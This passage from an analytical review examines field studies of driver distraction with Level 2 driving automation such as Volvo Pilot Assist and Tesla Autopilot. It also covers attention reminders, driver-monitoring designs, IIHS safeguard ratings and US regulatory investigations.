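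The borrowers were also unusual in that they had to drive at least 60 miles each weekday and own a smartphone that could connect to the car. These requirements favoured people with long commutes and a phone at hand. The borrowers were also better informed than most buyers, with an hour and a half of instruction that may have taught them when to look up, as accurate information did for the ACC drivers in the Chemnitz simulator. If so, their restraint came from training and might have lasted.

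The two groups also differed with the systems off. Borrowers driving by hand spent 7.8% of the time looking at things unrelated to driving, compared with 4.4% for owners. Trust in automation can't explain a difference in manual driving. Borrowers may have had to search for the controls of an unfamiliar car. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, found that people without Level 2 experience took longer over tasks on the centre console or instrument panel than experienced users did. If unfamiliar controls raised the borrowers' figure for manual driving, their driving with the systems on would look careful by comparison.

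The systems also do not necessarily cause the extra secondary tasks among owners. An owner who wants to answer a message may switch on both functions first because he thinks that is safer. The video would then show more texting with the systems on, even if he texted no more in total than he would have in an older car. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a brief distraction may be less risky with the systems on than in manual driving. The type of road may also have mattered, because both groups used the two functions together mostly on motorways, and the researchers did not match the owners' clips by type of road or traffic.

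Many of the owners' cars may not have been Level 2. Some had lane keeping that only nudges the car back when it reaches the lane line. Dunn and colleagues were certain of continuous lane centring only in the Teslas. Among the twelve Tesla drivers, they found no particular difference in secondary tasks between driving with the systems on and off, though twelve people are too few to rule one out. The increase in secondary tasks among owners is therefore least certain in the cars that clearly met the definition of Level 2. With both functions on, 9.3% of the Tesla drivers' glances at things unrelated to driving were long, compared with 6.7% for all owners.

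There is also little evidence about changes over time. Dunn and colleagues assume that the novelty phase lasts at least several weeks, but they did not measure it. In the Chemnitz road study, trust in ACC settled after 3.5 hours. The average borrower used the systems for nearly ten hours over four weeks, so if trust in them settled as quickly, it would have done so in the second week. Much of the borrowers' video would then show drivers who had already lost their initial wariness.

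The borrowers' recordings could have shown whether behaviour changed during the month, but Dunn and colleagues report the four weeks together, although they drew clips from every week. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018), who first reported on these 120 people in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, collected weekly ratings of trust in the speed control and the steering. Dunn and colleagues did not compare those ratings with the secondary tasks, and inferred low trust from the same behaviour that trust was supposed to explain. Russell and colleagues concluded from the same recordings that secondary tasks were unrelated to whether the driver assistance was on, so even the finding that borrowers showed restraint depends on how researchers sample and analyse the video.

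Five owners had bought their cars less than three months before joining. When Dunn and colleagues left them out, the odds ratio for tasks involving eyes or hands rose from 1.81 to about 2, which they took as a possible sign of overtrust among experienced drivers. But the change is small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate (interval 1.20 to 2.74). The five new owners also stayed in the study for about a year, so they did most of their driving after they had become familiar with their cars.

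The drowsiness results do not fit the model. Dunn and colleagues expect drowsiness in the experienced phase, but the owners were almost never drowsy, and the borrowers were drowsy more often. Differences in when and how far people drove could explain this, but they could also explain part of the contrast in secondary tasks.

Klauer and colleagues combined four sets of recordings, including two of experienced Level 2 drivers and one of people without such experience. They found that drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off. This adds to the evidence that drivers do more secondary tasks with Level 2 on, but it is weaker evidence about learning, because the experienced and inexperienced drivers were again different people.

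Cooper and colleagues point out that no single study had shown drivers passing through these phases. To test the idea, researchers have to film new users from their first days and see whether secondary tasks increase more with the system on than in manual driving. The comparison is essential because people may also grow more relaxed about doing other things as they get used to any car. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) reports that secondary tasks in the Utah study became more common whether or not the automation was in use.

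## Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

IIHS and the AgeLab, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. They filmed these new users from their first days with a Level 2 system and compared how they behaved with the system on and off. Two groups of ten did more visual-manual tasks with the system on in the second half of the month than in the first. The other nine people did them almost a third of the time from the start.

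*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reported on ten S90 drivers. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) covered all 29 drivers. Its preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), gives the figures in the most detail.

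### The car, the drivers and the video

Volvo's Pilot Assist combines ACC with continuous lane centring. S90 drivers could use ACC alone, but not lane centring alone. In the owner's manual, Volvo recommends both functions mainly for long motorway trips in steady traffic, though drivers could switch them on elsewhere. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car warned them if its steering sensor detected no hands for an extended period.

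Each driver first spent about 90 minutes with a researcher, including time on a motorway trying out ACC and Pilot Assist. For the next four weeks they drove the S90 in place of their own car and switched the automation on when they liked. Twenty-two of the 29 drivers had never used ACC before the study.

A camera pointing down at the driver recorded 30 frames per second. Analysts marked every behaviour that lasted at least half a second, such as eating or holding a phone, and the researchers then reduced the record to one entry per second. The results are therefore shares of driving time, whereas the Virginia Tech researchers counted clips that contained a task. Reagan and colleagues kept only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar limited-access roads. They also dropped video too dark to read, so the results show little about driving at night. This left 138.8 hours and about 8,600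 miles of driving.

In the 2021 article, a driver was "disengaged" when doing a visual-manual task (one using the eyes and hands) with a phone or the car's controls, or when both hands were off the wheel. For the later work, the researchers added eating, drinking, grooming, reaching for things, and reading or writing on paper, and they reported hands off the wheel separately. Their broad total for visual-manual tasks includes holding a phone, which a driver can do while looking ahead, and pressing buttons on the steering wheel, perhaps sometimes to set the automation's speed.

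### The twelvefold figure and its correction

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues published the first version of their paper in November 2020, under the same title as the 2021 article. It covered twenty people, ten in the S90 and ten in a Range Rover Evoque with ACC but no lane centring. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), Reagan said S90 drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the beginning. He also said they were more than twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

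The researchers then found errors in how they had coded the S90 video. After they recoded all of it, the twelvefold figure became seventeenfold, and "more than twice" became more than three times. They also left out the Evoque drivers, whose video had not gone through the same checks. The 2021 article is the corrected version, but the older account is still in circulation. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Continued Use of Automated Driver Assistance Systems Found to be Associated with* (2020) describes twenty volunteers.

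In its correction notice, IIHS says the seventeenfold figure is relative to the beginning of the study, but this is probably a mistake. In the preprint, the odds ratio for taking both hands off the wheel is 17.4 relative to manual driving in the same two weeks, and 9.55 relative to driving with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

Reagan and colleagues state in the preprint that the 2021 article analysed an earlier version of the data from group A, the first of their three groups. The 2025 article therefore adds two new samples, groups B and C. All three groups drove the same two cars and were studied by the same team.

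### From the first two weeks to the last two

The researchers split each driver's month in half and compared Pilot Assist with manual driving in each half. The table gives the total for all visual-manual tasks. The odds ratios come from a statistical model that accounts for repeated observations of the same driver, so they can differ from ratios calculated directly from the percentages.

| Group and weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist | Time on visual-manual tasks, Pilot Assist | Time on visual-manual tasks, manual | Odds ratio, Pilot Assist against manual (95% interval) |
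|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 5.7% | 12.1% | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 18.8% | 16.8% | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 7.4% | 12.8% | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 24.7% | 9.6% | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 31.8% | 15.2% | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 33.7% | 18.7% | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B both did significantly less eating, grooming and the like with Pilot Assist on than off, though their total secondary-task activity did not differ significantly. The drivers who borrowed cars in the Virginia Tech study showed similar restraint.

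In the last two weeks, group B was clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. Group A was not clearly more distracted on the total measure, as its drivers had also become more distracted in manual driving, which narrowed the gap. However, they were significantly more likely with Pilot Assist than in manual driving to manipulate a phone (odds ratio 3.35, interval 1.54–7.28) and to eat, groom or do similar tasks (1.36, 1.00–1.85). The odds ratio of 17.4 for taking both hands off the wheel has a wide interval (3.44–87.9), so the true figure could be far smaller or larger.

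The second table compares each group's last two weeks with its first two, again for all visual-manual tasks.

| Group | Manual driving | ACC alone | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 (1.04–1.85) | 1.15 (0.90–1.46) | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) |
| B | 0.87 (0.59–1.30) | 1.75 (0.91–3.37) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) |
| C | 1.53 (1.26–1.86) | 1.15 (0.64–2.04) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |

With Pilot Assist, the odds rose about as much in group B as in group A, though the rise in the total was significant only in group B. The two groups changed in different ways. Group A's drivers took both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time in the first half and 6.2% in the second, while group B's drivers almost never did. Group B also used phones and the car's controls less as the month went on. Its rise came entirely from eating, grooming and similar tasks, which rose from 1.1% to 24.0% of the time. Group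 B therefore repeated the 2021 study's general result, but not the hands-off driving and phone use that had made that study newsworthy.

Both rises are based on very little driving, which is why their intervals are wide. In the last two weeks, the ten people in group A used Pilot Assist for a combined total of one hour, or an average of six minutes each, counting only the driving that the researchers could analyse. They had both hands off the wheel for about four minutes of that hour. In group B, the 24.0% amounts to about nine minutes, most of which could have come from one driver.

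Some of the rise may also have come from drivers giving up on the system. In all three groups, drivers used Pilot Assist for fewer hours in the second half of the month. Reagan and colleagues suspect that some drivers tried the automation cautiously and decided against using it. Their cautious use would then count only in the first half, so the average could rise even if nobody's behaviour changed.

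Reagan and colleagues attributed the 2021 result to trust that developed with use. The drivers answered surveys about their attitudes to technology at the start and end of the trial, but the researchers inferred from the video that trust had grown and did not measure it week by week.

### Adaptive cruise control alone

Drivers' behaviour with ACC alone was inconsistent. Group A did fewer visual-manual tasks with it than in manual driving, with odds ratios of 0.73 (0.58–0.92) in the first half of the month and 0.60 (0.46–0.79) in the second. The odds ratio for group B was 1.00 in the first half and 2.01 (1.62–2.50) in the second. For group C, it was 1.23 (1.11–1.37) in the first half and 0.92 in the second, which was not significant.

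These figures are hard to interpret because S90 drivers who used ACC alone had chosen not to use Pilot Assist on that stretch of road. They may have made that choice because the lane markings were poor or the traffic was difficult, and either would also be a reason to put the phone down.

The Evoque drivers had no such choice, so their results are a cleaner test of ACC. IIHS reported in 2020 that they were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with ACC on than in manual driving, and that this tendency grew over the month. They did not text more as they became familiar with ACC, and they were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel when using it.

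Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*, appear to have reanalysed data from these drivers. Among ten people who drove with ACC for four weeks, the odds of driver disengagement rose more with ACC than in manual driving, so people can become more distracted even with a system that leaves the steering to them. In this group, however, the odds of the riskiest behaviours, manipulating a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, rose only in manual driving.

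Other papers use recordings from the same programme. FenderBender (2019) describes an analysis of where volunteers used the systems in the Evoque and the S90. Telematics Wire's *IIHS study finds drivers significantly more likely to speed* reports that 40 drivers were 24% more likely to exceed the limit on motorways with the systems on. Many of the same people probably appear in several of these papers, so counting papers would exaggerate the number of drivers studied.

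### Why group C was distracted from the start

Between groups B and C, the researchers and Volvo changed several things at once.

Volvo's dealers updated the software in both cars during routine maintenance, though the researchers hadn't asked them to. Group A drove before the June 2017 update, group B between that update and another in July 2018, and group C after both. After the 2017 update, Pilot Assist kept steering in places where it had often gone inactive, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. Group B had this improvement too, yet its drivers did visual-manual tasks for only 7.4% of their Pilot Assist time in the first two weeks, even though a system that rarely goes inactive gives drivers fewer reasons to watch it.

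The software is a weak explanation for group C. The 2018 update made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent, with a clearer picture, a change from amber to red, and repeated tones, which should have made drivers more careful, at least with their hands. Group C's drivers did take both hands off the wheel more with Pilot Assist than in manual driving (odds ratios of 11.3 and 8.44 in the two halves), but only for about four seconds at a time on average, compared with eleven seconds for group A in the last two weeks. Volvo also told the researchers that the updates let drivers steer more by hand before the lane centring went inactive. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers accustomed to systems of that kind were more inclined to take an active role.

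Exposure is a better explanation. For groups A and B, the researchers recruited people who commuted five days a week with at least half an hour of motorway each way. For group C, they asked instead for at least 100 miles of motorway driving a week. Group C supplied 74.3 hours of usable driving, compared with 35.6 for group A and 28.9 for group B, and used the automation for much more of it. In the first two weeks, the average driver in group C used Pilot Assist for two hours, compared with about ten minutes in group A and fourteen in group B.

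"Weeks 1 and 2" therefore covered very different amounts of experience. A driver in group C might have been cautious for the first three commutes and relaxed by the fourth, and the two-week average would hide the change. In the 2025 article, Reagan and colleagues favour a related explanation, that these drivers spent many hours on roads where the system works well. But groups A and B changed after only a few minutes of use each. If people need hours of trouble-free driving before they relax, those two groups should hardly have changed. The researchers could test this explanation by plotting distraction against each driver's hours with the system instead of calendar weeks.

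The training also changed. Groups A and B heard descriptions based on Volvo's material, which stressed where the automation was meant to work and what its limits were. Group C heard more about the benefits, and a researcher demonstrated the automation before they tried it. Group C's description may not have been idealised like the one some drivers read in the Chemnitz simulator, but its emphasis on benefits could likewise have made drivers less cautious from the first day. Reagan and colleagues mention the training as a possible influence but cannot separate its effect from those of the other changes.

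Finally, group C's nine drivers may have included some with unusual habits. Across all their driving, they held a phone for 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% in group A and 0.8% in group B. They also spent 9.4% of the time in hands-free voice conversations, compared with 1.4% in group A and 0.3% in group B. Reagan and colleagues suggest that news coverage of a planned Massachusetts ban on handheld phones may have discouraged groups B and C from manipulating them, but group C's drivers evidently still held them.

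With Pilot Assist on, group C used phones or the car's controls about a quarter of the time but manipulated a phone less than 1% of the time. Much of the group's apparent distraction was probably from holding a phone, which is less dangerous than typing on one.

One or two heavy users could have produced much of this. In the first two weeks, the raw percentages for phones and car controls (24.2% with Pilot Assist, 7.7% in manual driving) imply almost four times the odds with the system on. After accounting for who was driving, the model gave an odds ratio of only 2.01, with an interval (0.83–4.84) that includes 1, or no difference. The people who used their phones most may also have done much of the Pilot Assist driving. In the same group, one driver who liked to steer with a leg accounted for 87% of the hands-off driving with ACC in the last two weeks.

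Greater exposure and the change in training are both more plausible explanations for group C's behaviour than the software. With only nine drivers, chance is also a serious possibility.

### How 30% of the time became "30 percent more"

When IIHS announced the results in September 2024, it said that drivers in group C were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. This figure applied only to group C, and it was about twice the group's share in manual driving. Motor1's *IIHS* misreported it as distraction being 30 percent more frequent with the systems on.

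A Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2024) applied the 30% to all 29 volunteers. The share across all hours of Pilot Assist driving was about 29%, but only because group C did more than four fifths of that driving. That figure doesn't describe the typical volunteer, who belonged to group A or B and was distracted far less in the first two weeks.

Volvo told Reuters that drivers may look at the road less with Pilot Assist because they feel safe, and that this does not reduce overall safety. It cited its own studies but gave no figures. Reagan and colleagues partly agree, since eating a sandwich should be safer, other things being equal, when the car is keeping its lane and distance. But nobody had yet shown whether that benefit outweighs the risk from drivers doing such things more often.

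They also describe their data as a benchmark for a less refined version of the technology. The 2017 S90 checked for hands on the wheel, and some current systems also monitor the driver's eyes. But not all newer cars monitor drivers better. Motor1 reports that IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 systems in 2024 and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

### What manual driving in the same car can show

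The trials had no group that drove manually throughout the four weeks. The researchers could only compare each person's driving with Pilot Assist to the same person's manual driving, which does not show what would have happened without the automation.

The rise in distraction during manual driving in groups A and C could be due to drivers getting used to the car and its cameras, or to a habit they picked up with Pilot Assist on and carried over. A group without automation would have helped to separate the two explanations.

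Like the Virginia Tech owners, these drivers may have saved tasks for when the system was on, without doing more of them in total. Saving tasks this way is harder when a study assigns whole days of manual driving, such as the control days in the Utah study.

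## Four weeks with Tesla's Autopilot, and what attention reminders teach

Car makers use attention reminders to get distracted drivers to supervise the system again. To see how people adapt to them, another team from IIHS and MIT's AgeLab lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people for a month each. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports that as the weeks passed, drivers triggered more initial reminders but let fewer escalate, and spent more of the time around the reminders on secondary tasks. The journal version, published in May 2025, has the same main findings.

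### How Autopilot warned its drivers

The 14 drivers, 12 of them men, ranged in age from 25 to 58. None had used a Level 2 system before. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. They then drove a combined 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel. The car checked this by measuring torque, the turning force on the wheel, so a lightly resting hand might not register. When the car detected no torque for a while, it began a sequence of warnings on the central touchscreen, the only display in the car. The 2020 Model 3 also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor drivers at the time.

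| Stage | On the screen | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a message to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | None |
| 2 | The icon turns red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| 3 | The same, with the light flashing faster still | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red icon and a message that Autosteer, Tesla's lane centring, is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | The car slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot until the trip ends |

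Drivers usually stopped the sequence by nudging the wheel. The timing varied with what the driver was doing and what was happening on the road, and three times the car went straight from the first stage to the fourth. The cars ran twelve software versions during the study, and Mueller and colleagues did not examine whether the updates affected behaviour.

Analysts coded the drivers' hands, eyes and secondary tasks frame by frame, from ten seconds before each warning sequence to ten seconds after it. Because they did not code the rest of the driving, the results don't show how distracted drivers were over whole trips or whether they were more distracted than when driving manually.

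### More reminders, fewer escalations

The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Of these, 98% ended at the first stage, after three seconds on average. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| Week | Warnings that ended at stage 1 | Escalated warnings | Of which lockouts | Stage 1 only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated, per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
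| 1 | 793 | 38 | 9 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 866 | 17 | 4 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 8 | 2 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 9 | 1 | 331 | 1.5 |

Per mile with Autopilot on, warnings that ended at the first stage were 26% more frequent in the fourth week than in the first (95% interval 15% to 38%). Escalated warnings were 64% less frequent, but the interval is wide (23% to 83%) because there were so few of them.

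The rates per 1,000 miles come from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers. Dividing 72 escalations by 12,161 miles gives 5.9 per 1,000 miles, more than the model's estimate for any week, probably because a few people had far more escalations than the rest. The total number of warnings also varied between drivers, with an average of 276 and a standard deviation of 381. The preprint also gives an average of 653 Autopilot miles per driver, which would make about 9,100 miles for 14 people, not 12,161. The rates per mile may therefore be somewhat off, though the raw counts moved in the same directions.

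Around warnings that did not go past the first stage, drivers had both hands off the wheel for 33 percentage points more of the time in the fourth week than in the first. The share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points. These activities included hands-free calls and talking to passengers, as well as using a phone or eating.

The share of time drivers spent looking down or over their shoulder also rose by 9 percentage points, while the share spent looking at the central screen fell by 8. These changes nearly cancel out, so the share spent looking at the road can hardly have changed. Drivers seem to have looked less at an unfamiliar screen and more at their phones and other things. The researchers could not tell whether someone using the screen was checking the speed or choosing music, so they counted all screen use as related to driving. Some of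 the first week's distraction may therefore be missing from the figures, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

### Why fewer warnings escalated

The average length of warnings that ended at the first stage fell from 3.45 seconds in the first week to 3.08 in the fourth, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned to respond faster. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about as long to put one back in the fourth week (2.81 seconds) as in the first (2.77). The time saved must have come from other cases, perhaps from drivers who already had a hand on the wheel.

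Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel just before 52% of the warnings that ended at the first stage, counting only those where the video was clear enough to code. The same was true of 31 of the 46 escalated warnings that analysts could code, and in eight of nine lockouts a hand was already on the wheel when the sequence began. A driver new to Autopilot who is already holding the wheel may not understand why a picture of hands has appeared. Once she knows that the car detects turning of the wheel rather than touch, she can end the warning at once.

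Some early escalations may therefore have been due to confusion, and drivers can become less confused without becoming more attentive. The video doesn't resolve this, because the coders counted any touch as a hand on the wheel. A driver with one finger on the rim would count even if he was looking at a phone.

All 16 lockouts involved four drivers, one of whom had 12. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, which Mueller and colleagues see as a sign that slowing the car and locking the driver out deter misuse. That is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from one person, and nobody in the trial drove a car without lockouts for comparison. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout. They may have missed the message or not understood that the lockout would last for the rest of the trip.

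### Learning to nudge the wheel

People tend to repeat an action that stops an unpleasant signal, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. In the 2020 Model 3, a small turn of the wheel stopped the warning whether or not the driver looked up, so drivers could learn to turn the wheel without learning to watch the road. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the systems can train people to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

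Drivers' behavior just before and after the warnings supports this explanation. When a warning ended at the first stage, drivers spent 26% of the ten seconds before it and 23% of the ten seconds after it on activities unrelated to driving. They looked at the road for 77% of the time before the warning and 74% after it. During the warning, which lasted about three seconds, that share fell to 56% because drivers were looking at the screen where it appeared.

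The warnings had more effect on drivers' hands. Drivers had no hands on the wheel 48% of the time before these warnings and 35% after them. But this effect wore off faster as the month went on. When drivers let go of the wheel again, they did so about a second sooner after the warning ended in the fourth week than in the first.

Drivers also had little reason to avoid the first stage. Mueller and colleagues note that many regular users of Level 2 systems find reminders only mildly annoying but find a lockout much more unpleasant. The researchers had expected drivers to learn how long they could look away before the consequences became serious, and so to look away more often but for shorter periods, with more initial reminders and fewer escalations. The weekly counts fit that prediction.

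Counting warnings can therefore mislead us about how attention changes. Suppose a driver reads her phone once for 30 seconds in the first week, and the warning escalates. In the fourth week she reads it six times for ten seconds each, and ends each warning at the first stage. Her reading time has doubled to a minute, but someone who counted only escalations would see a drop from one to none and conclude that she had become more attentive.

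A statistical model in the preprint shows how much experience can hide distraction. For every additional 10 percentage points of time that drivers spent on activities unrelated to driving, the odds that a warning would escalate were 1.09 times as high (1.02 to 1.17). Each further week in the study multiplied the odds by 0.64 (0.47 to 0.88). If a driver goes from no such activities to spending half the time on them, the odds rise by a factor of 1.09⁵, or 1.54. One more week of experience brings them back to 1.54 × 0.64, or 0.99 times the starting odds, even though the driver is much more distracted. These are rough estimates, because only 30 escalated warnings had complete enough video to include in the model.

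Initial reminders are not a reliable measure of attention either. About half went to drivers with a hand on the wheel, some of whom may have been watching the road closely. The same caution applies to the rise in warnings that the AAA Foundation reports from the Utah study.

The change in behaviour may have been partly for the better. Crash risk rises the longer a driver looks away, so six short lapses may be safer than one very long one. IIHS adds that if short lapses become frequent enough, the attentive periods between them are worth little. Mueller and colleagues did not measure how this trade-off between the length and frequency of lapses affected safety.

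The trial also does not establish whether the drivers' trust changed. A person can learn when a warning will escalate without believing that the car steers any better than on the first day. The drivers were getting used to the Model 3 as well as to Autopilot, and Mueller and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They also do not know whether the drivers' habits had settled by the fourth week. The MIT researchers are following Tesla owners in their own cars for longer periods to find out.

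### Cameras instead of steering sensors

AAA (2022), the American motoring organisation, calls driver monitoring direct if it uses a camera facing the driver and indirect if it uses only steering input. Direct monitoring has an advantage at Level 2 because supervising the system depends mostly on the eyes, and a driver who looks up to end a camera-based reminder has at least looked at the road.

General Motors has used this approach since it introduced Super Cruise, which lets people drive with their hands off the wheel on certain roads. GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* (2024) describes how a small camera on the steering column and infrared lights on the wheel track the position of the driver's head and eyes. If the driver isn't paying enough attention, the car gives a series of alerts. Some newer models, such as the 2025 Cadillac Escalade IQ and 2025 Chevrolet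 Tahoe, also monitor the driver when Super Cruise is off.

Even when a camera monitors the driver, the car needs a rule for when to stop or postpone a warning. If a very short glance is enough, drivers can learn to give very short glances. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found this weakness in BlueCruise, the hands-free system of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), on two crashes in 2024, concludes that brief glances at the road reset the timer for distraction alerts. A driver could therefore spend most of a period looking away without any single glance away being long enough to trigger an alert. The monitor could also register attention to something else in the driver's line of sight as attention to the road.

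Both the Model 3 and the Mach-E accepted a brief action as a sign that the driver was still supervising. The glance accepted by the Mach-E is the better sign because it can reveal a hazard, but a driver may need to look for longer to notice that the car ahead has stopped. The NTSB therefore recommends that Ford's monitoring account for short distractions that add up over time. Under such a rule, another brief glance would not be enough to postpone the alert.

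Longer use of a monitored system has also produced more favourable results. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) followed drivers for 14 months, over 5,913 trips and 354,768 miles, with a Level 2 system that was not yet on sale. The system monitored the drivers and gave escalating alerts. The drivers responded quickly and complied at high rates, and the researchers found no evidence that they began to ignore the alerts as they grew used to them (habituation). Russell and colleagues likewise found that the 120 Virginia Tech borrowers responded well to takeover requests.

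These findings are compatible with those from the Model 3, whose drivers did not ignore warnings either. They responded to nearly all of them within seconds, then returned to what they had been doing. A quick response shows that the driver noticed the alert. To find out whether alerts also make drivers more attentive, researchers need to look at the time between alerts and compare drivers' glances and secondary tasks in the first month with those in the fourteenth.

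Owners' accounts suggest that sensor type is only part of the explanation. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving when the system was on. Users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were especially likely to report activities that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.

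*Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (Automotive Fleet, 2022) reports an IIHS survey in which 53% of users of Super Cruise, which monitors drivers with a camera, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist users answered very differently even though both systems required hands on the wheel. Because these owners chose their own cars, the survey can't show how monitoring affects drivers, but it does show that a camera alone does not keep owners from thinking of a Level 2 car as self-driving.

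### How IIHS rates the safeguards

IIHS began rating the safeguards of Level 2 systems in March 2024. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position. It must give visual and audible warnings to a driver who isn't watching the road, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It must also not discourage the driver from steering, and must be unavailable when automatic emergency braking is switched off.

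As of January 2026, IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* rated none of the 14 systems good overall. The table shows seven of them, and the other seven were all rated poor overall.

| System | Cars | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate with Advanced Drive | 2022–24 Lexus LS | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | 2023–24 GMC Sierra | Marginal | Poor | Good |
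| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | 2023–24 Nissan Ariya | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | 2021–24 Ford Mustang Mach-E | Poor | Acceptable | Good |
| Tesla Autopilot, version 2023.7.10 | 2021–23 Tesla Model 3 | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta), version 2023.7.10 | 2021–23 Tesla Model 3 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | 2022–24 Volvo S90 | Poor | Poor | Poor |

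The ratings describe how the systems work, and a better rating doesn't guarantee a more attentive driver. The two Ford systems in the Mach-E were the only ones of the 14 rated acceptable for driver monitoring, and none scored higher. The NTSB nevertheless found serious gaps in the same model's driver monitoring. BlueCruise's overall rating was poor partly because drivers could use it with other safety features switched off, which is unrelated to where they look.

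Super Cruise received a poor rating for monitoring although it tracks the driver's eyes. One reason may be that IIHS also wants the car to detect where the driver's hands are, because a driver who is looking ahead with both hands full will take longer to steer. Later S90s were rated poor for both monitoring and reminders, so the weaknesses of the 2017 car in the Volvo trials persisted in that model line.

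### Rules and investigations

The United States has no standard performance requirements for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, and in March 2026 the NTSB said they were urgently needed. The NTSB, which can only recommend rules, asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to have monitoring that can minimise disengagement and misuse. It pointed out that IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, already used stricter tests. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, is binding in the countries that apply it. It requires Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn a driver who is not.

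NHTSA has instead acted against particular systems. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to give Autopilot stronger warnings and more controls against misuse. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether those changes were enough. The Model 3 trial and the IIHS ratings both covered software from before the recall. Tesla has also added the cabin camera to its driver monitoring since the trial, so the trial's warning counts can't be assumed to apply to current Teslas.

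Two further investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more ambitious Level 2 system. NHTSA opened one in October 2025 after reports that cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that this investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles and that complaints had reached 62 by December. Many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers they must be ready to intervene at all times.

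The other investigation began in October 2024 and concerns fog, sun glare and airborne dust, which can block the cameras' view of the road. Tesla's software is supposed to detect such conditions and alert the driver, but NHTSA found evidence of crashes in which it did not do so in time. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* says this step means the agency has reason to think the problem may be real and significant. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* counts more than 3.2 million vehicles: the 2016–2026 Model S and Model X, 2017–2026 Model 3, 2020–2026 Model Y and 2023–2026 Cybertruck.

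The visibility alert in these cases differs from an attention reminder, which responds to what the driver is doing. The alert is meant to signal that the system can no longer detect its surroundings properly. A driver who has answered hundreds of reminders in time may come to expect that the car will always warn him before he is needed, but no Level 2 system is guaranteed to do so.

NHTSA has also proposed two studies of how drivers and monitors work together. The first (NHTSA, 2025) would use focus groups and on-road driving with up to 264 people in Level 2 cars that have driver monitoring. The second, proposed in June 2026, would be an experiment with a prototype that combines the driver's gaze and heart rate with the car's position in its lane and the time left before a possible collision. Such a monitor could distinguish a two-second glance at the radio on an empty road from the same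 glance behind a braking lorry, which neither a steering sensor nor a simple timer can do.

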